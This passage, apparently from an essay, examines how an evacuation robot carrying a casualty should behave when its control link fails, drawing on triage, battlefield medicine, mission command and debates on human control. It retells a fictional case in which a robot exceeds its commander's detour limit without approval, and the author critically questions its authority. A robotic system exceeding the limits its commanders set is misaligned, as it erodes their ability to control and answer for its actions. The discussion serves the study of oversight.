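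The basic argument seems right. If the law requires all possible measures, the duty grows as technology makes more measures possible. Retter similarly notes that robots can reach people when sending medics to collect them would be too dangerous. An army that routinely sends robots for its own wounded would struggle to claim that it could not send one for a wounded enemy in the same place.

But the choice is seldom between a life and $35,000, because other casualties may need the same robot. Ukrainian units have used up four or five robots on a single evacuation, and "all possible measures" probably does not require them to do so while other people are waiting. Rego accepts that resources are limited and suggests that armies budget for this duty in advance, which would help them buy robots in the future but would not relieve a current shortage.

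Rescue by robot can still endanger people. Rego acknowledges that a robot's movements may give away positions and that its operators have to stay within range. An unconscious enemy can't climb aboard, so someone has to go out and lift them. Rego's argument is therefore strongest for enemy wounded who can move by themselves or who are already with the soldiers loading the robot. The price in the essay comes from a news report about such a case, in which a robot helped a wounded Ukrainian soldier leave with a Russian prisoner.

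The legal status of operators who do both medical and combat work is less clear. Article 25 of the Convention protects auxiliary medical personnel, such as trained stretcher-bearers, while they carry out medical duties. Rego compares medical drone operators to them, but doubts that someone who also flies attack drones should be protected in the same way. The proposed solution is for medical units to have their own operators, who would do no attack or reconnaissance work. This would make their status much clearer, but a small unit may not have enough people. In the running case, the operator was steering an ammunition delivery when the link failed, so the enemy could lawfully have attacked the operator even though the robot was carrying a casualty.

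Rego's argument applies when a wounded prisoner and a wounded comrade are waiting beside a robot with room for only one. If the prisoner's need is more urgent, the ban on non-medical distinctions points to taking the prisoner first. Soldiers may find that very hard to accept, particularly if the next robot is days away.

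## How does triage ethics rank a casualty against a mission?

Choosing between a wounded prisoner and a wounded comrade is a triage problem, because both need the same space on the robot and a medic can compare their injuries. Triage has no scale for comparing a wounded soldier with a load of ammunition, though that choice can feel like the same kind of problem. Medical ethics still matters in the running case, mainly for what it implies about delay, travelling without a medic and people's duties to a patient they have already taken on.

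### Triage categories and evacuation times

CoTCCC is the committee that writes the US military's guidelines for treating combat casualties. Under its *Supplement A (Triage in TCCC) to TCCC Guidelines*, responders sort the wounded twice. On the first pass, they classify a casualty as urgent if the person is dying now and a quick measure, such as a tourniquet, could save them. Everyone else is non-urgent.

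The second pass is slower and sorts casualties into three categories. An urgent casualty will survive only with immediate surgery, rapid resuscitation or other advanced treatment. A priority casualty has a serious injury but can wait longer for surgery. A routine casualty either has minor injuries or is "expectant", meaning responders expect the person to die and keep life-saving treatment to a minimum.

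Evacuation requests use the same words with time limits attached. *Comparison of Medical Precedence Terminology*, a table in US military guidance on moving patients, allows a helicopter or ground ambulance one hour to evacuate an urgent casualty, four hours for a priority casualty and 24 for a routine one. A separate label, urgent-surgical, covers casualties who need surgery near the front before they can travel farther. The US Air Force, however, allows 24 hours for a priority patient on its fixed-wing aircraft.

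The one-hour limit is partly an administrative choice. The U.S. Army's *Shifting the Paradigm* calls the golden hour "a policy, not physiology" and reports that Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered 60-minute evacuation missions in 2009. A casualty does not become impossible to save once the hour has passed, so a robot that has missed the limit still has good reason to hurry.

The casualty in the running case was probably urgent when first triaged because of the bleeding. Once the soldiers had controlled it, the casualty might have dropped to priority, but the unconsciousness is a reason to keep the higher category. If the casualty also had a penetrating head wound, older guidance could have lowered the category. Beam, in *Medical Ethics on the Battlefield*, reprints guidance from a 1988 NATO surgical handbook that lists unresponsive patients with such wounds as expectant. CoTCCC's *Tactical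 Combat Casualty Care (TCCC) Guidelines* (2026) reject this as an automatic rule. A unit still using the old list might label the casualty routine, and a commander who heard only "routine" could reasonably let the delivery go first.

The categories can therefore influence the mission without ranking anyone against it. *Triage in Action*, the paper behind the two-pass scheme, stresses clear communication between medical and non-medical personnel, which is one reason to use the same words for triage and evacuation. A leader who hears "urgent" should start arranging evacuation as soon as the tactical situation allows, before completing the mission. This is about as close as triage comes to putting a casualty ahead of a delivery, and the leader still decides whether the tactical situation allows it.

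The handbook that Beam cites defines the aim of triage as "the greatest good for the greatest number of wounded and injured men". The soldiers at the second position are not wounded, so this aim does not cover them.

One could compare the casualty with the mission by counting expected lives. Suppose that finishing the ammunition delivery would reduce the casualty's chance of survival from 70 to 55 per cent, and that six soldiers hold the second position. If the ammunition lowered each soldier's risk of death by three percentage points, the delivery would save 0.18 expected lives and lose 0.15, so it would come first. If it lowered the risk by two points, it would save only 0.12, and the casualty would come first. Nobody can forecast a firefight that precisely. The calculation is also no longer triage, because it depends on a judgement about the battle that medics have no special ability to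 make.

### Care under fire

Tactical combat casualty care has three phases: care under fire, tactical field care and care during evacuation. In the first, the opening instruction is "Return fire and take cover." Casualties who can still fight may have to keep fighting. Responders then get the casualty to cover, try to prevent further wounds and, if the situation allows, stop life-threatening bleeding. They generally leave the airway until tactical field care, when they have set up security and can treat the casualty properly.

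Returning fire also protects the casualty and whoever is trying to help, so this order does not necessarily support putting the mission first. Delivering ammunition to another position does not protect the person on the robot, so care under fire gives little support to finishing the delivery (E). It gives more to taking the covered route (A) and to waiting briefly under cover (C). But the sequence assumes that somebody will begin proper treatment behind cover, and nobody on the robot can.

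CoTCCC explicitly puts the mission ahead of one treatment. Responders should not perform CPR during evacuation if it would compromise the mission or deny lifesaving care to other casualties. This is weak support for a general rule, because CPR rarely works after a severe combat wound. The same priority may not apply to a treatment with a good chance of saving the casualty.

### Which injuries can wait

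The harm a delay causes depends on the injury. Most of the times below come from CoTCCC and from *Early Anti-Rhabdomyolysis Infusion Therapy Before Tourniquet Release* (Lukiianchuk, Barg and colleagues, 2026), a study of Ukrainian soldiers with leg wounds. The entries on abdominal and soft tissue wounds come from the handbook that Beam reprints.

| Injury | What delay does |
|---|---|
| Uncontrolled bleeding from the femoral artery in the thigh | Unconsciousness within a minute, death soon after |
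| Blocked airway | Death within minutes |
| Tension pneumothorax (trapped air compressing the lungs and heart) | Shock and cardiac arrest without prompt treatment |
| Severe internal bleeding | Markedly lower odds of survival if blood or surgery takes more than an hour |
| Moderate or severe brain injury | Worse outcomes if surgery comes more than five hours after injury |
| Limb with a tourniquet on it | Irreversible damage from about three hours |
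| Stable abdominal wound without major bleeding | Tolerable for eight to ten hours, then more complications |
| Many soft tissue wounds | Usually tolerable for hours |

In the running case, a lot depends on why the casualty is unconscious. The cause could be a head injury, blood loss or ketamine, a battlefield painkiller that can also sedate. If it is sedation and the bleeding has stopped, two extra hours on the covered route may do little harm as long as the airway stays open. If the casualty is bleeding into the abdomen, the same two hours could be fatal, and the open road (B) might be worth the danger. When responders are unsure whether the cause is a brain injury or blood loss, CoTCCC advises them to err toward treating blood loss.

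The five-hour limit for brain surgery starts at the moment of injury, not when the casualty is loaded onto the robot. The MAUL robot's rescue mission in Operation Gver took almost six hours, so a robot sent from the rear might not bring back a casualty with a head injury in time.

An unconscious casualty's airway is at risk throughout the trip. CoTCCC recommends placing the casualty in the recovery position with the head tilted back, and checking the airway frequently because its condition can change. For a serious head injury, it also recommends a neurological check every five to ten minutes. A casualty riding alone for three hours would miss 18 to 36 of those checks. A jolt on rough ground could also roll the casualty out of position in the first ten minutes.

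### What long tourniquet times have done in Ukraine

Tourniquets save people who would otherwise bleed to death, but they cut off blood to the limb. Samarskiy, Khoroshun and Vorokhta describe a series of Ukrainian casualties from 2014 to 2022 who wore tourniquets for an average of about three and a half hours. Surgeons amputated in 3.7 per cent of cases, and 4 per cent of the patients died.

Evacuation has become much slower since then. Joint Trauma System's *Save Lives Learn When and How to Properly Use Tourniquets* reports that it sometimes takes 12 to 24 hours, often with the tourniquet on throughout, and that many casualties have lost limbs or developed kidney failure as a result. UNITED24 Media's *24 Hours With the Frontline Surgeons Saving Ukrainian Soldiers* describes amputation as certain after six hours with a tourniquet on. This gives a fair idea of what front-line surgeons now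 expect, but it is probably too strict as a general rule. In the earlier series, some tourniquets stayed on for more than six hours, and amputations were rare overall.

Taking the tourniquet off is dangerous too. When blood flows through the limb again, it carries potassium and muscle breakdown products into the rest of the body, where they can stop the heart or damage the kidneys. Lukiianchuk and colleagues studied 120 soldiers treated in the summer of 2023. After adjustment for how ill the patients were on arrival, the odds of dying were about a quarter as high for those who received protective fluids before the release as for those who received them afterwards. The study was not randomised, and the difference was not statistically significant before the adjustment, so the true benefit may be smaller. The treatment also requires someone to set up an infusion and watch the patient.

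These risks reduce the medical value of stopping at the second position (E) or returning to the first (D). CoTCCC advises responders to replace a tourniquet with a dressing within two hours if possible, but only if the casualty is not in shock and someone can watch the wound for new bleeding. Soldiers at either position could watch the wound while the casualty stayed with them, but not after putting the casualty back on the robot. After two hours, soldiers without medical training should leave the tourniquet alone unless medical personnel direct otherwise.

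A rule that counts only survival would not account for the loss of a limb. If the casualty has a tourniquet on one leg, the covered route may offer the best chance of survival, while the open road may offer the best chance of keeping the leg.

### Does medical need alone decide?

The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement in Times of Armed Conflict and Other Situations of Violence* (2023) holds that medical ethics are the same in war as in peace. Under it, physicians' primary obligation is to their patients, and they may distinguish between patients only on clinical grounds. Military medicine takes much the same view, at least officially. According to *An Overview to Military Medical Ethics*, all the member states of the International Committee of Military Medicine endorsed common principles in 2015 that also treat medical ethics as unchanged by war.

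In the running case, this view supports taking the casualty to the surgical team over making the delivery. It doesn't settle the choice between the covered route and the open road, since both serve the patient. Its ban on non-clinical distinctions doesn't apply, because there is only one patient aboard. The statement is also addressed to physicians, but an engineer or an officer probably set the robot's lost-link behaviour. If the army asked a doctor to approve a deliver-first setting, the doctor would have good grounds to refuse, but the commander might not feel bound by that refusal.

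In *Military-Medical Ethics and Just War*, Michael Gross rejects the idea that war leaves medical ethics unchanged. Armies go to war to win, and Gross argues that scarce medicine may sometimes go first to soldiers who can return to the fight. In the classic example, US Army doctors in North Africa during the Second World War gave limited penicillin to soldiers with venereal disease, who could go back to the front, ahead of men with battle wounds, who could not.

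If defeat at the second position would lead to many deaths, the same reasoning supports delivering the ammunition first. But military necessity depends on the particular situation, so somebody has to know that the position really is in danger, and a setting chosen months earlier can't establish that. Gross also thinks that only a side with a just cause can morally appeal to military necessity. That may be right as philosophy, but it is not much use as doctrine, because nearly every army believes its cause is just.

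Gross also argues from comradeship. Soldiers in a small unit may have duties to each other like those between family members, so a medic may treat a comrade before a stranger whose wounds are about as bad. The argument is weaker when the comrade has a slight wound and the stranger is dying.

Comradeship gives no clear answer in the running case. The soldiers who loaded the casualty may feel closest to that person, while the operator may have friends at the second position. The robot has no comrades, and whoever chose its settings may never have met any of these people. Loyalty to comrades could make a difference if the casualty were an enemy prisoner, but in that case the law forbids it from affecting the priority of treatment.

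### How rare should "mission first" be?

Beam, a retired US Army doctor, accepts that military need can override medical need but treats this as exceptional. Beam describes three models of triage. With enough staff and supplies, medics treat the worst injured first. When resources run short, they try to save as many lives as possible, which may mean passing over someone whose treatment would take too many resources. In extreme conditions, when a force is about to lose for lack of soldiers, medics may treat the lightly wounded first to return them to the fight.

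According to Beam, the modern US Army has never had to use the extreme model, although the penicillin decision followed the same logic. US doctrine has also moved away from it. The goal in the Army's 1985 planning manual was to return as many of the wounded to duty as possible. The 1994 edition ranks six aims for medical planners to follow when priorities conflict, with saving lives third and returning soldiers to duty last.

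Beam's main practical worry is morale. Soldiers take risks partly because they expect good care if they are hit. If they learn that the badly wounded are treated last, they may be less willing to fight and may start competing for treatment. Robots could cause a similar problem. Soldiers who heard that a robot had taken a wounded man to another firefight before surgery might refuse to load their own casualties, or throw the ammunition off first, so the army would lose deliveries as well as trust.

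Finishing the delivery may still be justified when the second position is about to fall. Beam thinks medical staff should work through extreme cases before they face one. But a robot that delivers first by default would apply the extreme model on ordinary missions too, even when the second position has plenty of ammunition.

### Does loading the casualty change the duty?

For this casualty, being taken along on the delivery is worse than not having been collected yet. Suppose the soldiers at the first position had kept the casualty with them while the robot went on to the second position, and had loaded the casualty when it came back. If the route to the surgeons ran past them anyway, the casualty would have reached surgery at about the same time as under option (E), but would have waited under cover, with people nearby to watch the airway. If a drone had destroyed the robot at the second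 position, the casualty would still be alive.

This comparison suggests why taking on a patient matters morally. A casualty on the robot has lost the care of comrades, the protection of the position and perhaps a place on another vehicle. The soldiers accepted those losses because they expected the robot to take the casualty to the surgeons. Someone still waiting to be collected may be in equal need but has given up nothing by relying on this robot.

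Medical ethics reflects the difference to some extent. The World Medical Association tells physicians not to abandon the wounded, but lets them consider their own safety, their competence and whether other care is available. Gross observes that medics who would treat comrades first may still refuse to leave an enemy patient once they have begun treatment. Ramiccio (2017), in *The Ethics of Robotic, Autonomous, and Unmanned Systems Technologies in Life-Saving Roles*, a paper for the US Naval War College, asks whether failing to send an available robot could itself be a form of patient abandonment. That seems to stretch the term, though a commander who leaves a working robot unused while someone bleeds still bears serious responsibility.

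Making the duty to a casualty on board too strong carries risks. If nothing could ever delay the trip once a casualty was loaded, commanders might hesitate to load anyone until the robot had finished its other work. Whoever happened to be near the robot would also gain an absolute claim over everyone else. Triage does not work that way, and medics are supposed to keep reassessing patients as conditions change.

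A more moderate view is that people who load a casualty must not leave that person worse off than waiting would have, unless there is a very serious reason. A short halt under cover can meet this standard. Returning to the first position (D) also looks better than it did before, because it restores most of what the casualty gave up. Finishing the delivery usually fails the standard, because it puts the casualty in more danger mainly to benefit other people.

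### Travelling without a medic

For years, the US Army's medical authorities opposed sending casualties far on a robot alone. In *Left Behind*, an article on the website War on the Rocks, Scharre (2014) describes three memoranda from the Army Medical Department's training centre, dated 2006, 2009 and 2013. In the latest, the centre allowed a robot to pull a wounded soldier a short distance out of danger, but insisted that "medical personnel must accompany patients" on longer evacuations. It also wanted uncrewed vehicles to be at least as safe as crewed ones.

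The concern was consistent with older doctrine. The Army's 1994 manual listed maintaining a medical presence with the soldier as the first of its six aims, ahead of saving lives.

Scharre, a former Army Ranger, accepted the objection for dedicated medical vehicles but not for casualty evacuation. He thought the commander on the ground should decide whether reaching treatment sooner outweighs the temporary loss of care. He also doubted that the memoranda bound commanders at all. The memoranda may still have discouraged investment, because a Defense Department planning document repeated the ban as general policy.

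NATO's HFM-184 group spent three years studying safety standards for uncrewed casualty evacuation and published its report in 2012. According to Scharre, the group found no justification for a blanket ban, since some vehicles might be safe enough and others not. Ramiccio, who helped write the report, explains that it dealt with cargo aircraft that soldiers might commandeer in an emergency for a short trip to a safer place where initial care could begin. The report is therefore good evidence against a blanket ban, but weak support for leaving a casualty alone on a ground robot for hours.

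By 2017 the Army Medical Department had drafted a more favourable policy but had not yet approved it. It is unclear whether the department has formally withdrawn the old position. NATO's doctrine does not require an attendant, but CoTCCC's 2026 evacuation plan still has medical personnel reassessing every injury once the casualty is on the vehicle, which assumes that they are on board.

Surman and Lockey (2024), in *Unmanned aerial vehicles and pre-hospital emergency medicine*, cite research showing that many military casualties need no critical intervention during evacuation and might be suitable for a flight without an attendant. They add that the receiving hospital could monitor patients remotely. But a robot's drive may take much longer than a flight, and remote monitoring stops when the robot loses contact. An unconscious person whose airway needs watching is among the worst candidates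 for travelling alone.

In the running case, the objection means that an hour on the robot is worse than an hour at the first position, even if the drones are equally dangerous in both places. This counts against a long wait under cover and any detour that keeps the casualty alone longer. The soldiers weren't necessarily wrong to use the robot, because they may have had no other way to get their comrade out.

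### What would the casualty choose?

In civilian medicine, a patient's consent counts only if the patient is free from coercion, understands the options and can act on the choice. Beam points out that combat undermines all three conditions. A wounded soldier may ask for an evacuation that nobody can provide, or agree to the only route anyone has mentioned.

The casualty in the running case can't consent. Doctors usually assume that an unconscious patient would accept treatment in the patient's interests. The same assumption can cover either route to the surgeons, and probably a reasonable wait. It is hard to extend to finishing the delivery, which mainly serves other people. Some soldiers would want their comrades to have the ammunition first, but nobody can presume this of someone who has never been asked.

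An army does not normally need a soldier's consent to put them in danger. In Beam's example, an officer orders a soldier to take a hill without discussing the risks. A commander might argue that the casualty is still a soldier and can be sent past the second position like anyone else. Beam answers similar arguments by saying that becoming a patient changes a soldier's claim on the system, and that most medical oaths forbid using patients as a means to someone else's end. Option (E) does not, strictly speaking, use the casualty, since the ammunition would arrive just as well without the casualty on board. But it does expose a helpless person to danger without consent, and also without an order if the commander never considered the casualty.

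A conscious casualty may reasonably want a say, especially when the choice is between a limb and a greater chance of survival. Two people with the same wound could disagree about whether to risk the open road to save a leg, and neither would be making a medical mistake. A casualty might also refuse the robot and choose to wait for a crewed vehicle. Soldiers should give that refusal considerable weight if waiting is a real option and the casualty understands how long it could take.

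The best time to ask casualties is before they receive strong painkillers and are loaded onto the robot. CoTCCC advises responders to disarm casualties who receive ketamine and to consider disconnecting their communications equipment. A casualty could therefore be awake on the robot when the link fails, but without a radio or clear judgement.

Units could also ask soldiers before anyone is hurt. Their answers might help with the choice between a faster route and a safer one. They would be much less reliable on whether to deliver the ammunition first, because few soldiers would want to tell their own unit to wait for it.

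## Can a commander settle the priorities in advance?

The commander is mainly the one who should decide whether the second position can wait for its ammunition, because the commander knows more about that position than a wounded soldier does and is responsible for both. Once the link fails, the robot can follow the commander's guidance only if it already has it on board. Armies have long had to give orders to people they might not be able to reach, and some researchers now want to do the same with robots.

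### Ordering the what and leaving the how

Under mission command, a commander orders what is to be achieved and leaves the subordinate to decide how. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), the manual on the American version, traces it to Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857 and trusted no plan beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. Prussian commanders gave their subordinates a goal, the resources to reach it and a time limit. Subordinates had to act on the situation as they saw it, even if that meant breaking earlier instructions. The manual justifies this approach on the grounds that no plan covers every possibility and no single person knows enough to make every important decision. One of its examples is a route that becomes impassable.

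Under continuous control, the operator makes every decision, so decisions stop when the link fails. A subordinate under mission command can carry on without contact because they already know what the commander wants to achieve.

Armies follow mission command less closely than their manuals suggest. The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) argues that the US Army's command style has become increasingly detailed, contrary to its doctrine. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) no longer treats mission command as the only approach, and describes a spectrum that also includes prescriptive orders.

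Robots probably need more prescriptive orders than people do. The US Army's field regulations of 1905 advised against detailed instructions when the sender could not fully forecast the conditions, and told commanders to stress the objective and leave the means open. This is good advice for a human driver, who can work out what the objective requires. A machine that can't do this needs more detail as conditions become less certain, because somebody has to spell out each case. In *Meaningful Human Command*, a chapter on responsibility for autonomous systems, Devitt (2023) expects orders for such systems to be more analytical than orders for people, with many more options approved in advance.

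Detailed orders bring back the problem that Moltke was trying to avoid. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. Character matters too. In a paper published by the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), Robert Bunker points out that machines don't understand honour, integrity or self-sacrifice. A human driver who risks a reprimand to get a casualty to surgery draws on such qualities.

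### A fictional evacuation

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), a chapter with the same main title as Devitt's, uses a short story to show how mission command might work with an evacuation robot. A loitering munition strikes near a team of soldiers and leaves one unconscious. The others control the bleeding, but the soldier needs surgery immediately and enemy air defences rule out an aircraft. The commander tells a UGV, in ordinary spoken language, to evacuate the soldier.

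The robot offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground and carries the highest risk of detection. Another runs off-road, partly under trees, where debris may block the way. The third is well concealed but steep, narrow and slow, and might exhaust the battery. The commander picks the partly covered route and orders the robot to put concealment before speed. It must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5 per cent to the expected travel time, the order is to "notify me with a recommendation".

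The track turns out to be dusty, so the robot slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3 per cent to the trip, and the commander agrees with the decision. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour around it adds 7 per cent. The robot sends a message, but it fails, and the robot takes the detour without waiting. Partway round, the commander receives the notification and approves the detour in reply. The robot delivers the soldier to a field hospital.

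Hepworth and colleagues present this as an example of mission command. The robot exceeded its limit to serve the larger intent, as they would expect a human subordinate to do.

### What the story leaves untested

The robot's decision was easy. On a 100-minute trip, the commander's limit was five minutes and the detour took seven. Waiting at the tree for a reply could well have taken longer than the two minutes in dispute. A detour of an hour, or one that passed close to an enemy position, would have been a much better test.

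The casualty's interests and the mission also never conflict on the road, because evacuating the casualty is the mission. The soldier's vital signs stay stable throughout, and the robot can monitor them. The closest parallel to the running case comes during planning, when the fastest route would get the soldier to surgery sooner but might draw fire onto the rest of the unit. The commander makes that decision personally, with a working link and estimates for each route on a screen, whereas nobody has made the equivalent decision in the running case.

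According to Hepworth and colleagues, the commander's intent was clear: save the life, maintain cover and avoid delay. The order ranks cover above speed, but neither the order nor the intent specifies how saving the life ranks against them. If the soldier's condition had worsened halfway, saving the life might have required taking the fast road while the order still required keeping to the trees.

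The limit is loosely worded. An order to "notify me" is not an order to ask permission, so on a literal reading the robot could take any detour as long as it sent a message. Yet Hepworth and colleagues call the detour "originally unapproved", which treats the 5 per cent as a limit on the robot's authority. The limit also applies only when the robot leaves its route, so it could have driven the planned track at half speed, doubling the travel time, without having to notify anyone. Software might not understand what the commander meant, as a human driver would.

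The late approval doesn't settle whether the robot had authority to take the detour. If a drone had destroyed the robot before the message got through, it would still have made the same choice, but nobody would have approved it. Any authority it had must have come from the order as it stood when the robot turned off the track, and that order did not mention lost contact.

In the story, the robot relaxes some of its constraints when it loses contact so that it can complete the mission. Many commanders would want this if the robot had to get around a fallen tree. They might not want it for a larger change of plan, especially since an enemy could then loosen a robot's constraints just by jamming it. An order should therefore state which limits still apply when the link is down.

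The story is weak evidence that mission command suits machines. Bunker had answered "yes and no" to whether commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative apply to them. Hepworth and colleagues change these answers to yes, with initiative kept within set bounds, relying partly on the story. But they wrote the robot to interpret its orders correctly, and they acknowledge that its capabilities are fictional, so its success can't show that a real robot would interpret them correctly. The commander in the story also chooses the route, which is a large part of the "how" that mission command is supposed to leave to subordinates.

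### An order for the running case

An order for the running case has to specify which aim takes priority. Australian doctrine offers a starting point. On operations, it generally puts the mission before personnel and personnel before resources. In training, personnel come first and the mission last, so a robot that kept its settings from an exercise could go to war with the mission ranked last.

The Australian Defence Force qualifies the operational ranking with "generally", so the ranking does not require the vehicle to go to the second position every time. It also tells commanders to let the importance of the mission determine how much risk to accept. A commander whose second position has enough ammunition for two days could put the casualty first and still follow this guidance.

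With invented numbers, the order might read:

- With nobody aboard, the vehicle delivers to both positions before dawn.
- Once soldiers load a casualty and set the casualty switch, the delivery gives way and the vehicle takes the covered route to the surgical team. Only an order that I give after the loading can put the delivery first, and that order lapses after one hour.
- If contact fails with a casualty aboard, the vehicle goes to the nearest marked cover and listens for five minutes. If no command arrives, it carries on to the destination set by the rule above.
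- Concealment comes before speed until the trip is running 30 minutes late, counting every cause. After that, speed comes first and the vehicle may use the open road.
- The vehicle must never carry a casualty toward the second position unless a delivery-first order is in force. It must never cross the stop line outside the surgical team until someone there releases it by hand.

Under this order, the vehicle would normally have left the first position for the surgeons while the link still worked, so it would already be going the right way if the link then failed. It would be heading for the second position only if the commander had heard about the casualty and still decided that the ammunition was more urgent. If the commander decided this at 01:00 and the link failed at 01:30, the vehicle would wait five minutes, continue toward the second position until 02:00, and turn back for the surgeons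 if it had not arrived by then.

A five-minute timer would outlast the short interruptions on the 1.7-kilometre evacuation described earlier, and five minutes is a fairly short wait for a casualty whose airway nobody is watching. The timer should restart only when an operator's command arrives, because a brief return of signal doesn't mean that anyone is steering the robot.

The order also helps people who are not on the vehicle. A commander who loses contact with it still knows roughly where it will go, and can send ammunition to the second position by aerial drone and tell the surgeons when to expect a casualty. If the robot interpreted the commander's intent for itself, the commander and surgeons would have to guess where it was going and when it would arrive.

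The prohibitions need particular care, because the vehicle should always be able to obey them. It can always refrain from driving toward the second position, but it can't obey "never stop in the open" if it has lost a wheel.

Even this order can go wrong. The one-hour limit could run out when the vehicle is 200 metres short of the second position, and it would then turn round with both the ammunition and the casualty still aboard. The commander could fix this by adding an exception for a vehicle within ten minutes of arriving, but would then have to plan for one that is nine minutes away from a position that has just fallen.

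### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes a fuller document, the "advance control directive", to govern an autonomous system during periods when people can't intervene. It borrows from medicine's advance care directive, which emerged in the 1970s so that patients could refuse unwanted treatment, such as tube feeding, near the end of life. The patient decides while still able to, and others act on the decision later, just as a commander would decide while there is still time to think. Devitt writes mainly about weapons, but one of the less controversial examples is a set of rules for robots sent into tunnels to help trapped miners, a task much closer to evacuation.

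The commander who prepares the directive works through simulated scenarios with lawyers, technologists, simulation experts and people with operational experience before signing it. That commander needs to know the machine intimately. More senior commanders need to understand the main decision points, and Devitt tentatively suggests that they should accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.

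Devitt lists nine kinds of content and leaves the details to each country. They include:

- the machine's capabilities and weaknesses
- the terrain and weather in which it can work
- the missions it may carry out
- the legal obligations that apply
- the commander's goals, values and risk preferences
- who is responsible for which functions
- how to recover a damaged machine
- what records it must keep for later review

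In the running case, the commander's goals and risk preferences would include whether the casualty or the ammunition takes priority. The section on responsibility could state that the soldiers who load a casualty must also set the switch.

Planning should also cover what a system will not do. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel near a stranded boat should help the people aboard if doing so would reveal its position, but does not answer the question. A similar question could arise if an evacuation robot passed another wounded soldier on its way to the surgeons.

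The proposal gives much less detail about how a directive ends. Each directive applies for a specified period, and lessons from one operation inform the directive for the next, but the nine items do not include an expiry date. An evacuation directive would need one, and should probably also lapse after certain events, such as a software update, a change of commander or a move by the surgical team. But if it expired during a trip, it could leave the vehicle on the road with a casualty and no instructions. It would be safer for expiry to prevent new trips but leave the old directive in force for any trip already under way.

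### Can anyone foresee enough?

Devitt reports that advance care directives have been somewhat useful for patients with dementia and for elderly patients in New York during the Covid-19 pandemic, but also cites extensive evidence that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Choices near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition, and discussing all the possible combinations beforehand is extremely hard. Devitt warns that anyone planning for autonomous systems in war should take this evidence seriously.

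Devitt replies that designers can limit what a machine does, so commanders may be able to plan acceptable behaviour for some of its functions. The machine's priorities will also stay as agreed. This helps to some extent, since the vehicle in the running case has only five broad options. But most of the uncertainty comes from the battlefield, including what the enemy does, and limiting the vehicle's options doesn't remove it. Fixed priorities are also not always good. In a hospital, a doctor and usually a relative interpret the patient's directive at the bedside, and they can see when it no longer fits. An evacuation robot without a link has nobody to interpret its instructions in this way.

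Simulation is a stronger reply. A commander can run the same evacuation hundreds of times with different failures and see what the directive produces, which no patient can do with their own death. This would probably have revealed the vehicle turning back 200 metres short of its destination, but it would not reveal anything the simulation's builders had failed to imagine.

A patient may sign an advance directive years before anyone uses it, but a commander can update an evacuation order the afternoon before a trip. The commander may still be wrong about the enemy, but should know where the surgical team is and how much ammunition the second position last reported. Commanders might therefore do well to put matters that change slowly in a long directive and that night's facts in a short order.

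The best reply may be that an imperfect directive only has to do better than the alternative, which is often a stop timer or a stored waypoint that someone chose without thinking about casualties.

Another difference from medicine, and a harder one to answer, is that the commander signs for somebody else's body rather than their own. Devitt acknowledges that the commander isn't physically at risk, but points out that they could suffer moral injury, meaning lasting psychological harm from being responsible for something they believe was wrong. That risk is a reason to expect commanders to take the directive seriously, but it doesn't mean the casualty has agreed to it. Asking soldiers for their preferences before anyone is hurt would bring the military version closer to its medical model.

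### Does someone have to be able to intervene?

Much of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns "meaningful human control", the idea that people must keep enough control over a weapon for its use to be lawful and for someone to be responsible. The term has no agreed definition. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, argue that a person has to catch failures that the machine's own safeguards miss, be someone a court can fairly hold responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives.

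They reject the Dutch government's view that control at the planning stage can be enough. They argue that conditions may change after launch, and that limits set beforehand are sufficient only if they confine the weapon so tightly in space and time that its choice of target can be reliably traced to a person.

Hepworth and colleagues think this approach requires supervision that is often impossible in war, because an enemy can jam the link. Constant supervision also gives up much of the benefit of autonomy. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, in which a commander delegates authority within set bounds. Devitt introduced the term for a scheme based on signed directives, while Hepworth and colleagues base theirs on mission command. Both schemes still depend heavily on communication before the robot sets out, and Hepworth and colleagues list communication between commander and robot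 as a main requirement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini write about weapons, and their argument is weaker for evacuation. A weapon that nobody can supervise can usually hold fire, which spares the people it might have killed, but an evacuation robot that stops may leave its casualty to die. Requiring that a person be able to intervene at every moment would force the robot to halt whenever it lost contact, whatever the danger.

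Some of their concerns still apply. Sending a casualty toward the second position affects that person's chance of survival as surely as many decisions about weapons do, and conditions can change just as quickly. The order above partly meets the objection by limiting the vehicle to a few destinations and making the delivery-first decision expire after an hour. Someone could trace most of what the vehicle did to a choice the commander made, which would be much harder if the robot had interpreted "save the life, maintain cover and avoid delay" by itself.

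van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, take a middle position. They distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise as it happens. Prior control allows more time to think but relies on older information. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and using real-time control for late adjustments. A machine may carry out a moral decision that people have already made, but it may not make one. They admit that the boundary is unclear when an instruction leaves room for interpretation.

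They also put eight soldiers through a search-and-rescue mission with robots in virtual reality. The soldiers valued human control, but some did not want the extra work of approving a robot's every action. They felt less in control when they did not know what the robot was doing out of sight. They said that missions seldom go entirely to plan and suggested giving the robots instructions for likely departures from it. The group was very small and the robots were simulated, but the soldiers' suggestion is close to what the running case needs.

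### Who answers for a death?

Suppose the casualty dies on the vehicle after the link fails. Hepworth and colleagues see no gap in responsibility, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment. Amoroso and Tamburrini worry that everyone in that chain may have a good excuse. They write about war crimes, and most deaths during evacuation would not be crimes, but the same excuses could come up in an ordinary inquiry. The table applies both views to the running case.

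| Person | If command assigns responsibility | If someone must be able to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Answers for the outcome, including any harm from unclear orders | Answers for sending a casualty beyond anyone's reach, but may say the events were unforeseeable |
| Operator | Answers for how they drove until the link failed | Answers while able to intervene, and hardly at all afterwards |
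| Designer | Answers for faults, such as software that ignores the casualty switch | Answers for faults and for leaving no way to intervene, but may point to the system's complexity |
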